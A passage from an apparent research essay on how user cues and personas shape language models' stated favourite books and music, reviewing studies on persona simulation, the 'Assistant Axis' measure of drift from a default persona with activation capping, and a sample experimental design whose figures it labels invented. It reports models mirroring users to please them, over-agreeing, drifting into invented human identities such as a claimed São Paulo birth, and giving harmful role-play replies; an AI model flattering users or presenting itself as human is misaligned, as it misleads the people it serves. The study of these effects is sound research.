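If the models treat inferred users in the same way, user mirroring could produce a caricature of the user's taste. A hint that the user is a young woman would then change a model's favourites by more than young women's tastes differ from other people's. Ma and colleagues stated the demographics outright, though, and gave the model little else. Assadi's half-French character also talked about wine and cheese until Assadi supplied the whole story.

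The results also cast doubt on inferring a persona from a list of favourites, which assumes that tastes go together in models as they do in people. For all 136 pairs of genres, Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one was associated with liking or disliking the other. The strengths among the personas correlated at only 0.06 with those among the people surveyed. Hip-hop and bluegrass were almost unrelated in the survey (0.07) but strongly related among the personas (0.61). The measure doesn't show direction, but since the models assigned bluegrass to white personas and hip-hop to others, liking one probably went with disliking the other.

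The over-liking explains some of this mismatch. When 96 per cent of personas like classic rock, too few dislike it for it to be strongly associated with much else. The associations also come from many personas, not from one assistant's answers. Even so, Claude may like both Orval and *A Pattern Language* for reasons unrelated to the people who like both.

### More detailed personas

A longer description does not necessarily produce a more realistic person. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including hobbies and physical appearance, and had eight models play them. For each persona, the models completed a personality questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions.

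In the questionnaire, the models that followed their instructions best also exaggerated the differences between personas most. Xiao and colleagues compared personas with high and low levels of each trait, dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. In personality research, group differences are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, and psychologists consider 2 huge. Every model whose scores correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels had an average difference above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. Some of this is unavoidable because the groups were meant to differ, but at 13.7, personas who are all supposed to be, say, outgoing hardly vary at all.

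The self-introductions included the persona's gender 89 per cent of the time and its country 86 per cent, but its age only 30 per cent and its social class 23 per cent. Attributes can affect taste without appearing in an introduction. Ma and colleagues found that wealthier personas were more likely to enjoy classical music, although income made almost no difference among the people surveyed.

The effect of a persona also depends on the subject of the question. In the moral dilemmas, the assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in any model's answers. Even if a user's apparent politics don't affect a model's moral judgements, they may still affect its favourite books. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized open-weight models. They didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models or ask questions about taste.

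Both studies suggest that experimenters shouldn't have a model write messages as if from different users. The messages would probably exaggerate gender and nationality and neglect class, which is what a test of the Berkeley persona needs to vary. It would be better to ask real people how they would phrase the question.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can measure whether a prompt has moved a model away from its default persona if they can inspect the model's internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues developed such a measure in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

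They began with 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, for 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked whether the answers were really in character. For each role that the model played fully in at least ten answers, Lu and colleagues averaged its internal activity while it wrote them. They also had the model answer the questions as itself, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between the averages:

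$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average activity for the default persona, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles. The position of a new answer is how far its activity extends in this direction. A high value means that the model is close to its default.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, without using the default persona. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were near one end, and bards, ghosts and bohemians near the other. In all three models this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, so the axis isn't just a product of the subtraction.

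Pushing a model along the axis changes its behaviour. Qwen, given a system prompt saying it was an economist, still named the Alibaba laboratory that built it when asked about its origins. After the researchers pushed it away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Claude's invented memories may also appear when it has moved away from its default persona, in which case they would be poor evidence about the persona that names its favourite books. But Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude, and Claude has also written as if it were human when answering an ordinary question about sugar.

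#### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then tested the three models in conversations where another model played the user. They ran 100 conversations of each of four kinds, with up to 15 turns each. All three models stayed close to the default while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. This happened whichever of three other models played the user.

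Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept a model near its default. It moved away when users confided in it emotionally, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience felt like or asked for writing in a particular voice. The content of the latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position.

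A plain question about books might bring a model most of the way back to its default persona, even after an emotional conversation. But titles already discussed could still influence its answer, so it is safer to ask in a new conversation with memory switched off.

#### Using the axis as a control

An experimenter using an open-weight model could record the model's position on the axis for each answer. If its favourites changed as it moved away from the Assistant end, a change of persona would be a likely explanation.

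Lu and colleagues also developed a way to stop the movement, called activation capping. If $h$ is the model's activity at one point in the text, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is a minimum position, they replace $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position. With a minimum of 2, a position of 1.5 rises to 2, and a position of 3 stays where it is. When they did this in several layers of the model, harmful replies to role-play prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent, without reducing scores on tests of ability. Asking for favourites with and without the cap would show directly whether drift had changed them.

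The axis measures distance from the default persona but not which persona has replaced it. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the default. The axis could also miss user mirroring completely, because an assistant that picks thrillers to please an oil worker is still behaving like an assistant.

### The verb and the options

The verb can change the question as well as the persona. In the film study, "recommend" turned a question about the model's taste into one about other people's. "Which books do you love?" is still about the model but asks for a feeling, and demands for feelings were among the messages that moved models along the Assistant Axis. Those messages were much more extreme, though; one told the model to describe what the air tastes like when the tokens run out. Nobody seems to have measured whether "love" moves models along the axis more than "choose"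 does.

An experimenter can test this by asking the question with several verbs that all concern the model's own choice. "Recommend" should be a separate question, not averaged with the others, because it asks about something different. On an open-weight model, the experimenter can also use the axis to check whether a verb moves the model away from its default. If "love" changed the titles and moved the model, it probably evoked another persona, but if it changed only the titles, it more likely gave the question a different meaning.

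The options can affect the answer in similar ways. The music survey's yes-or-no questions let a persona like all 17 genres, and Ma and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models too ready to agree. Asking "Do you avoid gospel music?" would test this, because a persona that says it both likes and avoids gospel is agreeing rather than expressing a taste. Making the persona choose three of the 17 genres would prevent it from liking them all.

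In Xiao and colleagues' personality questionnaire, the role-play model CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint of a five-point scale 83.7 per cent of the time and never chose 2 or 4. Yet when judging moral dilemmas, it used a wider range of the scale than any other model. Its tendency to choose the midpoint therefore depends on the material, as position bias does.

A list of options may also suggest what sort of person wrote it. Someone who offers Orval, Chimay and Westmalle is probably a different sort of drinker from someone who offers Bud Light, Coors and Natty Light. Open-ended questions avoid this problem, but if a study needs options, the experimenter can draw them at random from a large pool, show them in every order and include "none of these".

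### A design with 3,600 answers

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how far the favourite books of three assistants depend on who is asking. The design uses four user styles, such as plain professional prose, a teenager's text message, a formal letter and a chatty message in a regional dialect. It has five wordings of the question and three languages, say English, French and Hindi. Each combination gets 20 fresh conversations, which gives

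$$3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 20 = 3{,}600$$

answers. There are no names, options or system prompts, and account memory is off. People who actually write in each style should write the prompts separately in each language, because translating an English teenager's slang into Hindi may not produce anything a Hindi-speaking teenager would write. *Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, in LLMs and Cultural Values*, compare prompt language with cultural framing on a similar scale, with ten models and 11 languages, but for values instead of books.

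The overlap between two lists is calculated in the same way as consensus in the MAKIEval study, as shared titles divided by all the different titles. Two lists of five titles that share $k$ of them have an overlap of

$$J = \frac{k}{10-k}.$$

Three shared titles leave seven different ones, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Two shared titles give 0.25, and four give 0.67.

The experimenter then compares lists that differ in only one respect. For user styles, each combination of model, wording and language provides six pairs of styles, and each pair of styles provides 400 pairs of lists. With 45 such combinations, that makes 108,000 comparisons. The overlaps below are invented:

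| What differs between the two conversations | Pairs of lists | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34,200 | 0.43 |
| Wording | 144,000 | 0.40 |
| User style | 108,000 | 0.32 |
| Language | 72,000 | 0.25 |
| Model | 72,000 | 0.14 |

The first row is the most important because it shows how much the lists vary when nothing is changed. Repeating the same prompt gives an overlap of only 0.43. Without that baseline, the overlap of 0.32 between two user styles would look as if the model had replaced most of its list for a new user. Changing the style lowers the overlap by 0.11, while changing the model lowers it by 0.29, about 2.6 times as much. With these figures, each assistant would have a taste of its own that different users shift to some extent. If changing the style had also lowered the overlap to 0.14, it would be misleading to speak of "Claude's favourite books".

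In the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues analysed, only 17 per cent of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's linguistic features came from differences between personas. The rest came from differences between introductions by the same persona, so someone who collected only one introduction per persona could easily mistake this noise for individuality.

The 108,000 comparisons are not independent, because every list appears in many of them. To test whether user style matters, the experimenter can shuffle the style labels among the 80 lists for each combination of model, wording and language, then recalculate the overlaps. If the real drop is larger than nearly all the drops from a thousand shuffles, chance is unlikely to explain it.

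Average overlap can also miss things. A model whose repeated lists already have little in common leaves hardly any room for a further drop, however strongly it responds to the user. The experimenter should therefore also count how often individual titles appear with each style. Suppose that one model names *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in these shares of answers:

| User style | Share of 300 answers |
|---|---|
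| Plain professional | 70% |
| Formal letter | 60% |
| Regional dialect | 50% |
| Teenager's text message | 20% |

The average is 50 per cent. If all 1,200 answers were independent, its standard error would be about 1.4 points, which sounds very precise. But the experiment has only four user styles, and their shares have a standard deviation of about 22 points. As an estimate for users in general, the average therefore has a standard error of

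$$\frac{22}{\sqrt{4}} = 11 \text{ points}.$$

Asking the same four users another thousand times would barely reduce the standard error. Using twelve styles, with seven conversations per combination, would reduce it to about 6 points if the styles varied as much as before. This would need 3,780 answers, only slightly more than the original design.

### Plain English is a cue too

Researchers could avoid this work by using only the plain professional prompt and calling the result the model's default. Most studies of models' favourites do roughly that. The plain prompt is short, easy to repeat, and doesn't mention the user's job or tastes.

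But that style is itself a cue, as it was in Assadi's prompts. Rewriting the question in slang would only suggest a different kind of user. Removing the name doesn't solve the problem either, since the models that Pawar and colleagues tested favoured certain countries even without one. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to have written any given prompt.

The plain prompt still suits some purposes. A company that wants to know what its model says to office workers should ask as office workers do. To learn what the model says to the public as a whole, it should weight the styles by how common they are. If 70 per cent of users wrote plain professional prose and 10 per cent wrote in each of the other styles, the model above would name *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 62 per cent of conversations instead of 50.

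Neither figure is the model's true preference with the cues removed. The experimenter should report the average, state which users and wordings it covers, and give the range from 20 to 70 per cent. A title that stayed near 60 per cent for all four users would be much better evidence of a default persona than one with the same average that varied by 50 points between users.
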